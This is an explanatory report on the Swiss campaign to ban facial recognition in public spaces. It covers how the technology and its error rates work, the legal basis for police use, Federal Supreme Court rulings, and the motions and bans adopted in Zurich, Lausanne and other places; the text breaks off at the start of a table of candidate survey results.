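# Angela Müller and the campaign against facial recognition in Swiss public spaces

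## Facial recognition in Switzerland: the technology, its users and the law

Facial recognition software identifies people from pictures of their faces. Several Swiss police forces have used it to identify suspects, the federal intelligence service uses it to search its files, and the federal police plan to add it to their national fingerprint system in 2027. Since 2021, three civil-society organisations have campaigned for a ban on identifying people this way in publicly accessible places, such as streets, stations, stadiums and shopping centres. Angela Müller directs one of the three, AlgorithmWatch CH.

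AlgorithmWatch CH started work in late 2020, alongside a sister organisation in Berlin and with start-up money from the Migros Pionierfonds, a fund of the Swiss retailer Migros. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022*, the team grew from three people to five in 2022, and a multi-year grant from the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz followed the Migros money. Besides facial recognition, the group works on algorithms in public administration, in the workplace and on online platforms.

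Müller ran AlgorithmWatch CH's policy work from early 2021 and became director in November 2022, after Anna Mätzener left. The organisation's *Media resources* page now lists her as Dr. Angela Müller, Executive Director. Before becoming director, she had argued against facial recognition in two opinion pieces, in the magazine *Schweizer Monat* and the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*, and had written a journal article on what the EU's planned AI Act would mean for Switzerland. In October 2022 the Council of Europe appointed her to an expert group on algorithms in public administration.

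The campaign, "Gesichtserkennung stoppen" (Stop facial recognition), began on 18 November 2021 as a joint petition by AlgorithmWatch CH, Amnesty International Switzerland and the digital-rights association Digitale Gesellschaft. All three already backed Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition that was collecting signatures for an EU citizens' initiative against biometric mass surveillance, the coalition's term for using bodily data to watch people in public without specific cause. Only EU citizens could sign that initiative. According to Reclaim Your Face's *People across Switzerland reclaim their faces and public spaces!*, the Swiss petition gave everyone else something to sign. It was aimed at Swiss cities. In May 2022 the alliance handed over more than 10,000 signatures, and some cities have since voted for bans.

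### How a face becomes a match

Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture, which may come from a camera or an old photograph. It then measures the face, typically by the distances between fixed points, such as the cheekbones, or by the proportions of the mouth, nose and eyes. An algorithm reduces the image to a compact data record called a template, which the operator stores with a name. When a new picture arrives, the software makes a template from it and calculates how similar the two templates are. Simmler and Canova (2021), two lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, describe this basic principle in *Gesichtserkennungstechnologie* and assume that the Swiss police systems follow it, although the forces have not published the technical details. Since about 2015, the best systems have used neural networks that learn from large sets of images which features to rely on. Ramon,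 Barbey and Métille (2024) point out in *Face Recognition Technology in Swiss Law Enforcement* that the templates these networks produce need not contain anything a human would recognise as a face.

The calculation produces a score, and somebody has to set the match threshold, the minimum score at which the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold helps the system find more of the people the police are looking for, but it also matches more lookalikes (false positives). Raising it reduces those errors but causes the system to miss more wanted people, such as a man who has aged ten years since his police photo (false negatives). Better software and pictures reduce both kinds of error, but whoever sets the threshold still has to trade one against the other.

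Even a small error rate produces many false matches when a system scans many faces. Between 2017 and 2019 the police in Wales scanned about 500,000 faces at some 50 deployments, mostly large public events, and compared them with a list of wanted people. At a hypothetical error rate of one passer-by in a thousand, such a system would wrongly flag 500 people. The same problem arises when a single face is compared with a large database. If one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match, a search through 100,000 records will on average turn up one wrong candidate, whether or not the database contains the right person.

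Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. Biometric verification compares one face with one record to check whether people are who they claim to be. The automatic passport gates at Zurich and Geneva airports do this by comparing the traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport chip. In addition to this face check, the gates can query police and migration databases. Biometric identification compares one face with many records to find out who somebody is, and the person need not have claimed an identity or even know about the camera. The alliance wants to keep identification out of public places.

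Identification can happen live (real-time identification) or afterwards (retrospective identification). In a real-time trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the police connected the software to the existing cameras, and it produced a template of everyone who walked past. Hamburg's police used retrospective identification after the riots at the 2017 G20 summit. They gathered 100 terabytes of pictures and video from their own cameras, railway stations, the media and private individuals, turned the faces into templates and searched them for people they had already identified. Simmler and Canova consider a targeted search after the event generally less intrusive than live processing of a whole crowd. That seems right for a single image of a single burglar, but the Hamburg templates must have included a great many people who had only been near a camera.

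### Who uses it

Information on the use of facial recognition in Switzerland is patchy and sometimes contradictory. According to a position paper by the alliance on Amnesty International's website, the cantonal police of Aargau, Neuchâtel, Schaffhausen, St. Gallen and Vaud use it in criminal investigations. The paper also lists private users, including gyms that check members at the door and hotels that checked Covid certificates. The alliance complains that it is hard to find out who runs such systems and where.

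Simmler and Canova give some details for three of the cantons, based on press reports. Police in St. Gallen used the software to solve serious crimes by comparing images of suspected offenders with pictures in police databases. Aargau had done much the same since 2021, and Schaffhausen reportedly had a similar system. But Ramon and colleagues note that the Schaffhausen police told researchers for the technology-assessment foundation TA-Swiss that they did not use face recognition software, so Schaffhausen is best treated as disputed. As far as Simmler and Canova could tell in 2021, no Swiss force was identifying people live, and every known use was a search after an offence.

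In May and June 2023, Ramon and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 39 law-enforcement organisations to get information directly from the police instead of relying on press reports. Ten completed it. Eight of the ten used technology to process biometric data, mostly DNA and finger and palm prints. Five of those eight had used or were using such technology on faces, and the other three were considering it. The remaining two had no plans to use such technology. The results are now three years old and can't be turned into a national figure, because about three quarters of the organisations did not complete the questionnaire. Counting licences could also mislead, since a force may rely on another canton for this work. The police of Appenzell Innerrhoden, for example, process no biometric data themselves because they leave forensic work to St. Gallen.

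The Federal Intelligence Service also has facial recognition software. In April 2022, Digitale Gesellschaft asked to see two internal documents, the rules for using the system and the service's analysis of its legal basis. The service refused, and the dispute went to court. The full German text of the judgment, Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *A-4286/2022* (2026), includes the service's own account of the software. The service described it as a search engine for data it already held, one that can capture a person's key features and so draw new findings from old files. It also denied running any system for recognising faces without cause. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner saw both documents, found only general information in them and recommended in August 2022 that the service release them. The court let the service withhold whatever would reveal its operational and technical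 capabilities, so the public still cannot fully check its account.

### Facial comparison in AFIS

The biggest change on the way is to AFIS, the automated fingerprint identification system that the Federal Office of Police (fedpol) operates and the cantons also use. The present version dates from 2016 and was designed to last ten years, and fedpol is adding facial recognition as it replaces the system. The French company Thales won the contract in March 2025. The contract is worth 18.9 million francs and runs until mid-2042, according to Biometric Update's *Thales wins $21m contract for Switzerland’s AFIS*. The tender listed the face module as an option, but fedpol's *FAQ* on the project includes it as part of the package, with a start planned for the first quarter of 2027.

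fedpol calls the new function facial comparison. An authority submits a picture of an unknown person, for instance from a surveillance camera at a crime scene. The system checks the quality of the image, extracts a set of coordinates from the face, builds a template and compares it with the templates in AFIS, then lists possible matches by probability. Specialists go through the list and report to the authority. A match counts as a lead for further investigation and never as proof of identity.

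The accuracy of an identification depends heavily on those specialists. The top candidates on such a list are the people who look most like the suspect, and most humans are bad at telling similar faces apart. Ramon and colleagues cite research in which trained examiners differed widely in accuracy, and other studies in which training made little difference. They propose restricting the software to "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural talent for recognizing faces. Meike Ramon has an interest in this proposal because she helped develop the test the Berlin police use to find such people, but the criticism of ordinary experts holds regardless of the proposal.

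According to fedpol's *Facial comparison* (2025), the system may search only images that entered AFIS through police investigations, not photos from social networks or identity cards. The police may run comparisons only case by case and after an offence. They may not use the system for automatic real-time monitoring, for example through cameras in public places. The FAQ adds that live recognition has no legal basis and that there are no plans to create one for AFIS.

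Fedpol's own FAQ classes facial comparison as a kind of facial recognition, alongside live monitoring. In technical terms, facial comparison is retrospective identification, which checks one unknown face against many stored ones. Rules about whose pictures are in the database and when the police may search it set it apart from surveillance. These rules matter a great deal to people who have never been in a police file, but they are easier to change than a machine. Fedpol has not always described them in the same way. An older page presented the function as a tool for migration and border services too, which is hard to reconcile with a search that happens only after an offence.

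AlgorithmWatch CH warned about the plan in August 2026 in an interview on the news site watson, *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung* (Silini, 2026). Italy's recent decision to allow facial recognition prompted the interview. According to the article's introduction, Switzerland already uses the technology in another form.

### Does present law allow it?

Article 13 of the Federal Constitution protects privacy, and its second paragraph protects everyone against misuse of their personal data. Swiss legal scholars read that paragraph more broadly than its wording, as a right to decide about one's own data. In their view, the state restricts this right whenever it collects, stores or analyses personal data, even if it does not misuse the data.

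The state may restrict a fundamental right under the conditions of Article 36. The restriction needs a legal basis, and if it is serious, that basis must be a formal law, meaning an act passed by a parliament. It must also serve a public interest or protect other people's rights, be proportionate, and leave the core of the right intact. The Swiss argument is mostly about whether a parliament has ever authorised the police to use facial recognition. Hardly anyone disputes that catching criminals is a public interest.

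Biometric data that identify a person count as sensitive under the federal Data Protection Act. A face can reveal ethnic origin or signs of illness, and people can't change their face after a leak as they can a password. The federal act binds federal bodies such as fedpol, while cantonal and city police are subject to their canton's data protection act. Once the police investigate a specific suspicion, the federal Code of Criminal Procedure applies instead of either act. The Constitution and the requirement for a formal law apply throughout. The legal study *Visages en jeu, ou enjeux de la reconnaissance faciale* finds that general data protection principles, written to fit any technology, are sometimes hard to apply to facial recognition, and suggests more specific rules for some situations.

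Simmler and Canova go further and argue that police use is currently unlawful. They split a search into three intrusions: obtaining a picture of the unknown person, obtaining pictures to compare it with, and making the comparison. The police may well have a legal basis for filming a square or photographing a suspect. But the comparison is a separate and serious intrusion because it turns faces into biometric data, so it always needs its own formal law.

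The lawyers then look for a legal basis for police use of facial recognition. Swiss police may act without a specific law in a grave and unforeseeable emergency, but that exception does not cover a force that has planned ahead by buying software and building a database. The Code of Criminal Procedure contains a closed list of coercive measures, which expressly includes DNA analysis and the recording of bodily features but not face matching. The code's general rules on handling data are too vague, and if they were enough to allow face matching, they would allow any intrusion into personal data. For preventive work the police need cantonal law, where the lawyers find provisions on video surveillance but none on comparing the faces in the video. Zurich's police act, for instance, lets officers film public places in a way that makes people recognisable, but does not provide for comparing their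 faces.

The law probably needs to regulate how the police analyse images as well as how they obtain them. Simmler and Canova set out a reasonable counterargument, that the law may only need to cover obtaining the images because what follows is ordinary analysis, for which the software is a tool much like Excel. The best evidence against this view is a 2019 Federal Supreme Court ruling on the canton of Thurgau, which had been scanning number plates automatically and comparing them with other databases. The court treated the automated comparison as part of what made the intrusion serious. It required a formal law that specified the purpose, limited the databases and obliged the police to delete data they did not need. It is difficult to see why facial recognition would need less regulation.

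Ramon and colleagues mostly agree, but they find that the law expressly permits facial recognition at the border and, less clearly, at stadium entrances, where the police may check visitors against a federal database of violent fans. They would also let investigators use the software within a single case file, for example to find the accused in hours of lawfully obtained video, because no data leaves the file and no outside database is used. Since 2023, Lucerne's police act has allowed systems for analysing serial crimes, and an ordinance under it mentions real-time analysis with face recognition data. Ramon and colleagues consider the act too broad and imprecise to justify such analysis.

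For AFIS, fedpol relies on Article 354 of the Criminal Code, which lets the federal justice and police department compare biometric identification data, including photographs, to identify a wanted or unknown person. Fedpol adds in its FAQ that an ordinance explicitly covers facial images and that the Federal Data Protection Commissioner has approved the project. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, had made the same distinction in November 2022, when it replied to a parliamentary question that comparing two facial images is different from facial recognition and that Article 354 allows only the comparison.

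Ramon and colleagues disagree, arguing that Parliament had fingerprints in mind when it dealt with Article 354. As of 2024, the AFIS ordinance provided for automatic comparison of fingerprints only. They concede that a broad reading of the article could support case-by-case searches like those in AFIS, which they find defensible on proportionality because only people already in the system can be identified. fedpol's position is therefore much stronger than that of a cantonal force with its own software. Article 354 mentions photographs and comparison, but it authorises a federal department, so a canton would have trouble relying on it.

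The intelligence service claims more broadly that its general permission to process sensitive personal data is a sufficient legal basis. Digitale Gesellschaft replied in court that the law does not specify whether, when or for what purpose the service may use facial recognition, and that the service's independent supervisory authority had said so. In April 2026 the judges agreed with the association on the principle that processing biometric data is a serious infringement and needs a sufficiently specific statutory basis. They did not decide whether the service has such a basis, because the case was about access to documents, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment A-4286/2022* (2026). They did order the service to hand over the passages in which it explains why it thinks its software is legal.

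## The argument for a ban and the objections to it

Police use of facial recognition in Switzerland appears to lack a legal basis, but the alliance of Amnesty International Schweiz, Digitale Gesellschaft Schweiz and AlgorithmWatch Schweiz would want the technology kept out of public places even if a Swiss parliament passed a law allowing it. Their joint position paper from 2022, *Verbot des Einsatzes von biometrischen Erkennungssystemen im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (Ban on the use of biometric recognition systems in publicly accessible space), makes two arguments. The first is that the software makes mistakes, and makes more of them with women and people with dark skin. The second is that people who know they could be identified at any moment will give up lawful acts, such as joining a demonstration. The alliance treats this chilling effect as the central argument because it would apply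 even to software that never made a mistake.

### What the ban would cover

The alliance wants to ban anyone, including the police and shopping centres, from using biometric identification in publicly accessible space. The ban would cover identification by gait, eyes and voice as well as by face. The alliance's open-ended list of places includes parks, bus stops, schools, universities, libraries and stadiums. The main target is remote identification, which works without the person's knowledge, but the ban would also cover other biometric systems if their use in public could lead to mass surveillance. It would not cover verification, so the passport gates at Zurich airport could remain.

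The ban would apply to retrospective as well as real-time identification. Read literally, it would stop the police from running a picture from a station camera through AFIS, even to find a single murder suspect. The alliance's members do not always put the demand so broadly. In July 2026 the Swiss public broadcaster SRF reported in *Kritik an Londoner Gesichtserkennung* that Digitale Gesellschaft wanted a ban on live recognition in public. The group's co-director, Rahel Estermann, did criticise retrospective searches in the same article, calling them a grey area and complaining that nobody knows which photos the police use for comparison.

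### Errors, and who bears them

According to the position paper, the software recognises women and people with dark skin less well because its training images show too many white people and too many men. This leads to more false matches in those groups, which can result in an unjustified police check, a mistaken suspicion or an arrest. Müller gave the same explanation in Isabel Knobel's interview *«Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln»* (2024). She also said that people tend to follow what a system recommends, so a forecast becomes a decision in practice. She was speaking about algorithms in general, but this automation bias matters for facial recognition too, because fedpol relies on specialists to catch the software's mistakes.

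"Recognises less well" can mean that the software misses people it should match or that it matches people it shouldn't. If it overlooks a wanted woman, the police lose a suspect, but no innocent person suffers. The harm the alliance describes comes from false matches. These become more common in a group when the software has trouble telling its members apart, because pairs of strangers then get higher similarity scores and more of them pass the match threshold.

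The position paper gives no figures for this gap. *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025), an explainer from AlgorithmWatch, the sister organisation in Berlin, repeats the claim but gives none either. The gap varies with the algorithm, the threshold and the quality of the pictures, so a general claim about facial recognition is weak evidence about the product a Swiss force would buy. Judging AFIS would require error rates by sex and skin colour for the Thales software at the threshold fedpol will use.

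The overall effect of errors is easier to work out. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station, the police are looking for 10 of them, and the software detects 9. The number of false alerts depends on the false-match rate, which is the share of innocent passers-by whom the software wrongly flags.

| False-match rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
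| 0.5% | about 500 | 9 | about 2% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | about 8% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 9 | about 90% |

The top row uses the rate that AlgorithmWatch reports for the trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the system wrongly flagged about one person in 200, or 600 people a day. At 0.1%, the software correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people, but more than nine alerts in ten are still wrong because wanted people are so rare in a crowd. At 0.001%, an officer could reasonably act on an alert. That assumes the improvement comes from better software, because a police force that only raised the match threshold would probably catch fewer than nine wanted people.

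Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 people in the example belong to a group with a false-match rate of 0.5%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.05%. The group makes up a tenth of the crowd but accounts for 50 of the 95 false alerts. If both rates fell a hundredfold, the group would still account for more than half of the false alerts, but there would be only about one in total.

Better accuracy therefore greatly weakens the first argument, even if it never makes the errors equal. The argument can justify a quality standard, or a delay until the software meets one, but it's hard to justify a permanent ban with it. Better accuracy doesn't weaken the second argument, since the software scans all 100,000 faces whichever row applies.

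### The chilling effect

People crossing a square cannot tell whether a camera feeds facial recognition software, who runs it or whom it is looking for. According to the alliance, they therefore have to assume that they could be identified at any time, including later from stored video. Some will stay away from a demonstration, or from a bar that might reveal their sexual orientation. The alliance expects political activists and people who already face discrimination to be deterred most.

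Because the effect comes from the mere possibility of identification, the alliance argues it would persist even if police used the system only in a few narrow situations. It concludes that identifying people in public is inherently incompatible with fundamental rights and so fails the constitutional test of proportionality. The Berlin organisation also calls remote biometric identification "always disproportionate". Its most persuasive example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán planned to use facial recognition to identify and prosecute people who took part in Budapest Pride.

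This reasoning explains why the alliance rejects several compromises. It sees a more accurate system as a more effective surveillance tool, so it thinks a moratorium to let the software mature would make things worse. Pilot projects worry it because Swiss authorities may run them for a time without the usual legal basis, and a system that is already running is easier to make permanent, with less debate. In November 2025 Zurich's cantonal parliament voted 87 to 86 to allow such trials, as Bodoky reported in *Zurich cantonal council wants facial recognition in public spaces* (2025).

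The alliance also considers data protection law insufficient. The law requires a formal legal basis for processing biometric data, but a parliament can create one at any time, and some police forces have processed such data without one. Once the system exists, a parliament can extend its purpose by amending an existing law, which the position paper calls "mission creep". Data protection authorities also check only how public bodies handle data, not how a camera network affects public debate.

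There is little evidence for the chilling effect. The position paper cites no study that measures it, and the Federal Supreme Court, which has used the same idea, has said only that mass scanning could deter people. The effect would be difficult to measure because people who stay at home are hard to count and turnout at a demonstration depends on many other things. It is still plausible, and probably strongest where people have good reason to distrust the authorities, but little can be inferred from Budapest about how many people in Lausanne would skip a march.

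The argument may also count against ordinary cameras. If a possibility people cannot see is enough to deter them, these cameras already do so, because anyone who holds the footage could run it through software later. Nor could a passer-by see a ban any more easily than a strict set of conditions. The better case for a ban is that outsiders can check it more easily. A journalist who finds the software running in a public place has found a breach if no authority may use it there, but if the police may use it for serious crimes, somebody has to examine the searches one by one.

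Even a strong chilling effect would not by itself make every use disproportionate. In Swiss law a measure must be suitable and necessary for its aim, and the burden on the people affected must be reasonable in view of that aim. Looking for an abducted child in one station for two hours is therefore easier to justify than looking for shoplifters across a city for a year. The alliance could avoid this weighing by showing that any identification in public destroys the core of a fundamental right, because the Constitution protects that core absolutely. Its paper shows this, at most, for constant surveillance of everybody. The paper does give a good reason to expect narrow permissions to grow. This prediction about politics supports a ban as a precaution, but it does not establish that the technology is inherently disproportionate.

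### Serious crimes, London and graded rules

One objection to a ban is that facial recognition helps solve serious crimes. The alliance replies that the state already has extensive means of investigation and that security, though a legitimate need, can't justify a disproportionate measure. This reply is somewhat hasty, because whether existing means are enough depends on the case, and sometimes a few seconds of video are all the police have.

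Police do not always need face-matching software to use video evidence. A document of the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, Basel's cantonal parliament, describes violence in Bern that injured 18 police officers and caused more than 600,000 francs in reported damage. Video analysis identified 101 offenders, and in March 2026 the prosecutors also had masked pictures of unidentified suspects published. These identifications show how useful video can be, but they can't be counted as a success for facial recognition, because officers can also identify people by watching the footage or asking the public, and a ban would still allow both. The main drawback of a ban is that it would rule out database searches in cases where those methods fail and a search would have worked. Nobody in the Swiss debate has estimated how many such cases there are.

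According to SRF, the London police say they have arrested 2,500 people with live facial recognition since 2024 and plan to expand its use. That is roughly a thousand arrests a year, which is too many to dismiss. But the figure comes from the police themselves and counts arrests, not convictions. Judging the system would also require knowing how many faces it scanned, how many people it wrongly flagged, what the arrests were for and how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway.

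In the same article, Estermann responded by focusing on the people London's police did not arrest. She said that 99.9 percent of those under surveillance had nothing to do with any offence and that the system placed a whole population under general suspicion. Her percentage seems to be a figure of speech, but it is plausible, since 99.99 percent of the passers-by in the station example above are not wanted. The two sides can therefore agree on the arrests and still disagree on whether the police may check everyone to make them.

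A third objection is that a legislature could ban the worst uses and regulate the rest. Simmler and Canova's legal analysis could support this view, since they want a specific law on comparing faces and consider a targeted search after an offence less intrusive than scanning a crowd. The 2022 study by TA-SWISS, the technology-assessment foundation, recommended a ban on high-risk applications. According to Biometric Update's summary, it called for prohibiting autonomous real-time surveillance networks run by governments and fully automated law-enforcement decisions based on face recognition. Semi-autonomous systems could continue under close monitoring by trained staff who answer for the decisions.

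Müller told Knobel that the aim was not to demonise or ban algorithmic systems, and that they could make society fairer if their makers set out to do so. This view is consistent with banning one use of one technology, but the argument for the ban then has to rest on something particular to identifying people in public.

A ban and graded rules are closer than they look, since the alliance and TA-SWISS both reject live government surveillance of crowds. They disagree about retrospective searches, where a specialist checks the software's suggestions after a crime. The chilling effect of these searches is harder to judge. Searching for one burglar among people already in police files threatens few demonstrators, but the same software can be used to search for everyone who appears in the video of a demonstration, which threatens all of them. The alliance's warning about mission creep is strongest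 here, because graded rules would have to keep the first kind of search from leading to the second.

### What the Federal Supreme Court has decided

Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, has ruled on surveillance cameras and on software that scans number plates, and the two lines of cases point in different directions. The older line begins with *133 I 77* (2006), in which the judges let the city of St. Gallen keep video of public places for 100 days. The complainant had asked for two days, and a cantonal department had settled on 30. The judges noted that nobody watched the footage live and that officers looked at the recordings only once a criminal investigation had begun. They also gave weight to victims, for example of sexual offences, who may hesitate for weeks before going to the police. And they held that filming many people does not make the intrusion on each person more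 serious.

The Bundesgericht became much stricter when software started checking everyone. Its *151 I 137* (2024), a ruling on Lucerne's police act, summarizes the earlier cases. In one, concerning the canton of Solothurn, the judges applied a tougher test to automated systems that capture an indefinite number of people who have given no cause for a check. They found that the general wish to find people on a wanted list was not enough to justify checks on anyone, at any time and in any place. They added that total surveillance of society would violate the core of the right to decide about one's own data.

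This appears to contradict what the court said about numbers in 2006, but the difference is probably in what happens to the innocent majority. In most cases, nothing more happens to people recorded by a camera that nobody watches, whereas a scanner compares each of them with a database.

The Lucerne law let the police photograph number plates, vehicles and their occupants, compare the data automatically with police databases and build profiles of people's movements. The police could keep all the data for 100 days, even when a vehicle had produced no match. The judges struck the provision down because it served mainly to prosecute crimes, which is a matter for federal law, and was disproportionate for the preventive uses that remained. The 100-day period was therefore unacceptable here, although it had been acceptable for St. Gallen's video. The canton conceded that automated facial recognition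 in publicly accessible space was not permissible, and assured the court that officers would look at pictures of the occupants only after a number plate had matched. The judges pointed out that the law contained no such limit.

The judges upheld Lucerne's separate provision on analysing serial crimes, but only by reading it narrowly. They found no explicit basis in a formal law for automated face matching, which they held was required, citing Simmler and Canova among others. Under the provision, Lucerne's police may use facial recognition data to verify who somebody is, but not to search a database or video. The judges added that the provision would be a disproportionate basis for such serious intrusions because it also covered minor offences such as shoplifting.

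The most recent ruling, of 12 August 2026, was on Bern's police act. The act allowed the police to store vehicle data for 60 days, according to Der Bund (2025). The court struck out the storage of data that had produced no match, along with photographs of a vehicle's occupants, as disproportionate (La Télé, *La loi bernoise sur la police partiellement annulée par le Tribunal fédéral*, 2026). It did not strike out automated vehicle searches altogether. According to a document of the Stadtrat Bern, the city's parliament, the court did not decide whether the canton may force video surveillance on its municipalities, because no municipality had complained.

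Under these rulings, London's approach looks very hard to introduce in Switzerland. A system that compared every face in a station with a general wanted list would check people the way the scanners check cars, and it would be harder to avoid, because drivers can leave their cars at home. Storing the faces of people who matched no one on the list would meet the same objection as in Lucerne and Bern.

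But the court has not adopted the alliance's view that identification is inherently disproportionate. It has faulted laws for being too vague or too broad and set out what a better law would need, including a clear purpose, named databases, a time limit, prompt deletion and independent checks. Its remark about shoplifting suggests that it would weigh a face search against the seriousness of the offence, as graded regulation does. The court might well uphold a narrow law on retrospective searches for serious crimes. The rulings also concern police laws, so they do not settle what a shopping centre may do with its own cameras.

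The court will soon have to review Zurich's new police act, which Digitale Gesellschaft and other organisations and individuals challenged in August 2026. According to Digitale Gesellschaft's *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026), the act lets the police use AI systems that combine sensitive personal data from different sources and calculate probabilities about people.

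## What cities and cantons have decided

A Swiss city can ban facial recognition on its own cameras but has little power over anyone else's. Criminal investigations fall under federal law, most preventive police work under cantonal law, and shopping centres and other private operators under the federal Data Protection Act. A canton can do more than a city because it writes the police act, but it can't make rules for private cameras or criminal investigations either.

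The city of Lucerne can regulate only 32 cameras. According to Stadt Luzern's *Stellungnahme zur Motion 231* (2023), the city executive's reply to a proposed ban, 19 watch two old bridges, five are in the city library and eight are in a social services centre. None uses facial recognition. A municipal ban would not affect the cameras that the cantonal police run in the city.

### The petition and the council motions

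The alliance nevertheless addressed its petition to the cities. On 17 November 2021, the day before the petition opened, Luca Maggi of the Greens and Natascha Wey of the Social Democrats filed a motion and a postulate in Zurich's city parliament. A motion obliges the executive to propose a measure, while a postulate only obliges it to examine one. Six days later, the Social Democrat Benoît Gaillard submitted two draft regulations and a postulate in Lausanne. A motion followed in St. Gallen in May 2022, the month the alliance handed over its signatures. On 1 June, Zurich's parliament sent the motion and the postulate filed there to the city's executive.

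The timing and the texts suggest coordination. The postulate by Maggi and Wey (2021) repeats the alliance's arguments almost point by point, including the rejection of a moratorium. Digitale Gesellschaft, a member of the alliance, also hosts Gaillard's drafts on its website. In the draft on the police, *Interdire l’usage des technologies de reconnaissance faciale et biométrique à des fins* (Digitale Gesellschaft, 2021), Gaillard warns that the technology would allow mass identity checks of everyone in an area.

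Lausanne's executive gave the clearest answer to the campaign in December 2023, when it wrote that a ban would also respond to the call of several non-governmental organisations. The three organisations campaigned jointly and councillors did the work in the parliaments, so there is no basis for crediting Müller personally with any local vote.

Reports of these successes often overstate them. Amnesty International's *Verbot Gesichtserkennung*, an overview from August 2023, lists the proposals in Zurich, St. Gallen, Lausanne and Basel-Stadt as accepted. At that point, acceptance meant only that a parliament had sent a proposal to the executive. In Lausanne, for example, the city parliament's decision of 28 March 2023 asks the executive to study the draft on cameras and report back (Conseil communal de Lausanne, 2023). A year later, a member of Zurich's cantonal parliament told her colleagues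 that Lausanne had already introduced a ban, but Lausanne did not vote on one until 14 months after her speech.

| Place | Instrument | Dates and votes | Legal text | Last recorded stage | Does it cover police and private operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (city) | Motion and postulate | Filed 17 Nov 2021; sent to executive 1 June 2022; key clause passed 62 to 57 on 1 Nov 2023 | No automated identification by city cameras or from their footage | Wording settled, final vote to follow (Nov 2023) | Police: no. Private: permit needed to film public ground |
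| Lausanne | Two draft regulations and a postulate | Filed 23 Nov 2021; camera ban passed 6 May 2025, none against, 1 abstention | No automatic biometric identification by city cameras or from their footage | Ban adopted (May 2025) | Police investigations: no. Private: advice only |
| St. Gallen (city) | Motion | Filed 24 May 2022; sent to executive 13 Sept 2022 | None by Aug 2023 | With the executive (Aug 2023) | Undecided |
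| Lucerne (city) | Motion | Filed 12 Jan 2023; sent to executive 1 Feb 2024 | None yet at that stage | Executive to draft a ban (Feb 2024) | Neither |
| Geneva (city) | Motion | Filed 26 Jan 2022; sent to committee 2 Nov 2022 | None by Aug 2023 | In committee (Aug 2023) | Undecided |
| Basel-Stadt (canton) | *Anzug*, a request to examine | Filed 9 Feb 2022; sent to government 23 March 2022 | None by Aug 2023 | With the government (Aug 2023) | Undecided |

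Other places have since taken up the issue. The parliament of the canton of Basel-Landschaft passed a similar proposal to its government. In the city of Bern, Joggi, Böhner and colleagues (2024), in *Regelung zur Gesichtserkennung und Massenüberwachung*, asked for a ban worded much like Zurich's. The executive of Kreuzlingen, a town in the canton of Thurgau, concluded that it could not use biometric recognition under its existing rules, because they cover filming people but not analysing the film with special software. Until those rules change, Kreuzlingen has roughly what Lausanne voted for, but without a ban.

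### What Zurich and Lausanne banned

Zurich's ban is part of a revised data protection ordinance, which the city parliament debated on 1 November 2023. The wording is in the minutes, Gemeinderat Zürich's *Substanzielles Protokoll 65. Sitzung des Gemeinderats von Zürich* (2023). The ban's first paragraph, from the executive's draft, bars city video surveillance from using any technology that makes automated identification possible. The second, which the left added against the advice of the responsible committee, forbids anyone to run the footage through such technology later. The Green Liberal Maleica Landolt thought the addition unnecessary because the first paragraph already covered every technology. But the addition closes a gap, because the first paragraph is about the camera system, and somebody could copy the footage and search it elsewhere.

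If a criminal case requires the footage, the rules of criminal procedure decide how the authorities may use it. The ordinance also doesn't bind the city police when they do police work. Maggi told the parliament that the ordinance was about places where the administration films, and Moritz Bögli of the left-wing Alternative List pointed out that most state surveillance would go on as before. Maggi and Wey's postulate had asked the executive to examine how to make the city police do without the technology, for instance through internal orders. The executive proposed to close the postulate along with the rest.

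Zurich tried to regulate private cameras indirectly. Federal law decides what private operators may do with personal data, but a city may regulate special uses of its streets, such as market stalls. The majority in the city parliament argued that filming the street is also a special use and so requires a permit. Michael Schmid of the Liberals (FDP) replied that, by this logic, a long look out of the window would need one too. The parliament then voted 62 to 56 to remove an exemption for cameras that film no more than a metre of public ground, although the city's head of security warned that the permit rule would be disproportionate without it. This part of the ordinance looks vulnerable in court. Even if it survives, it does not restrict facial recognition inside a shopping centre.

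Lausanne's executive, the Municipalité de Lausanne, was more cautious about the city's powers. In its *Réponse aux deux projets de règlement et au postulat* (2023), it backed a ban on biometric identification by city cameras but admitted that this would change nothing in practice, because no city camera used the technology and the city had never planned to use it. Even in football stadiums, the city preferred to post staff who are good at remembering faces. The executive called private cameras too numerous to count and offered only to advise their owners against facial recognition when they contact the city.

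The dispute was about the police. Gaillard wanted the article that lets officers ask people for their papers to also bar them from identifying anyone from pictures or video. The executive objected that Lausanne's police take orders from prosecutors when they investigate crimes, that federal law overrides any city rule on this, and that the canton would probably refuse to approve such a rule. It also assumed that federal law would let a prosecutor order facial recognition, which Simmler and Canova dispute.

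The objection holds for investigations but is weaker for identity checks on the street, which often don't involve a prosecutor, as one committee member pointed out, according to Conseil communal de Lausanne's *Rapport de la commission Nº 89* (2024). But Gaillard had already accepted that a city regulation was probably the wrong place for such a rule, and the committee voted five to one, with six abstentions, to recommend dropping it.

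On 6 May 2025 the full parliament adopted the ban on facial recognition in the city's cameras with no votes against and dropped the police rule by 48 votes to 30, according to the minutes in Conseil communal de Lausanne's *Première partie de la 19e séance du mardi 6 mai 2025* (2025). The adopted text is much narrower than the ban on all facial recognition systems on the streets that World Radio Switzerland reported. It covers the city's own surveillance cameras, whether facial recognition is used live or afterwards, and leaves the police free to use whatever cantonal and federal law allow.

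### What election candidates said

National politicians seemed to want much more. Before the federal elections of October 2023, the online voting aid Smartvote asked candidates whether automatic facial recognition in public spaces should be banned. The alliance publicised the results, and Swissinfo's *Survey finds majority of Swiss candidates against automatic facial recognition* reports that about 80 percent favoured a ban, though this figure combines two different answers.

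| Candidates for | Yes | Rather yes | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
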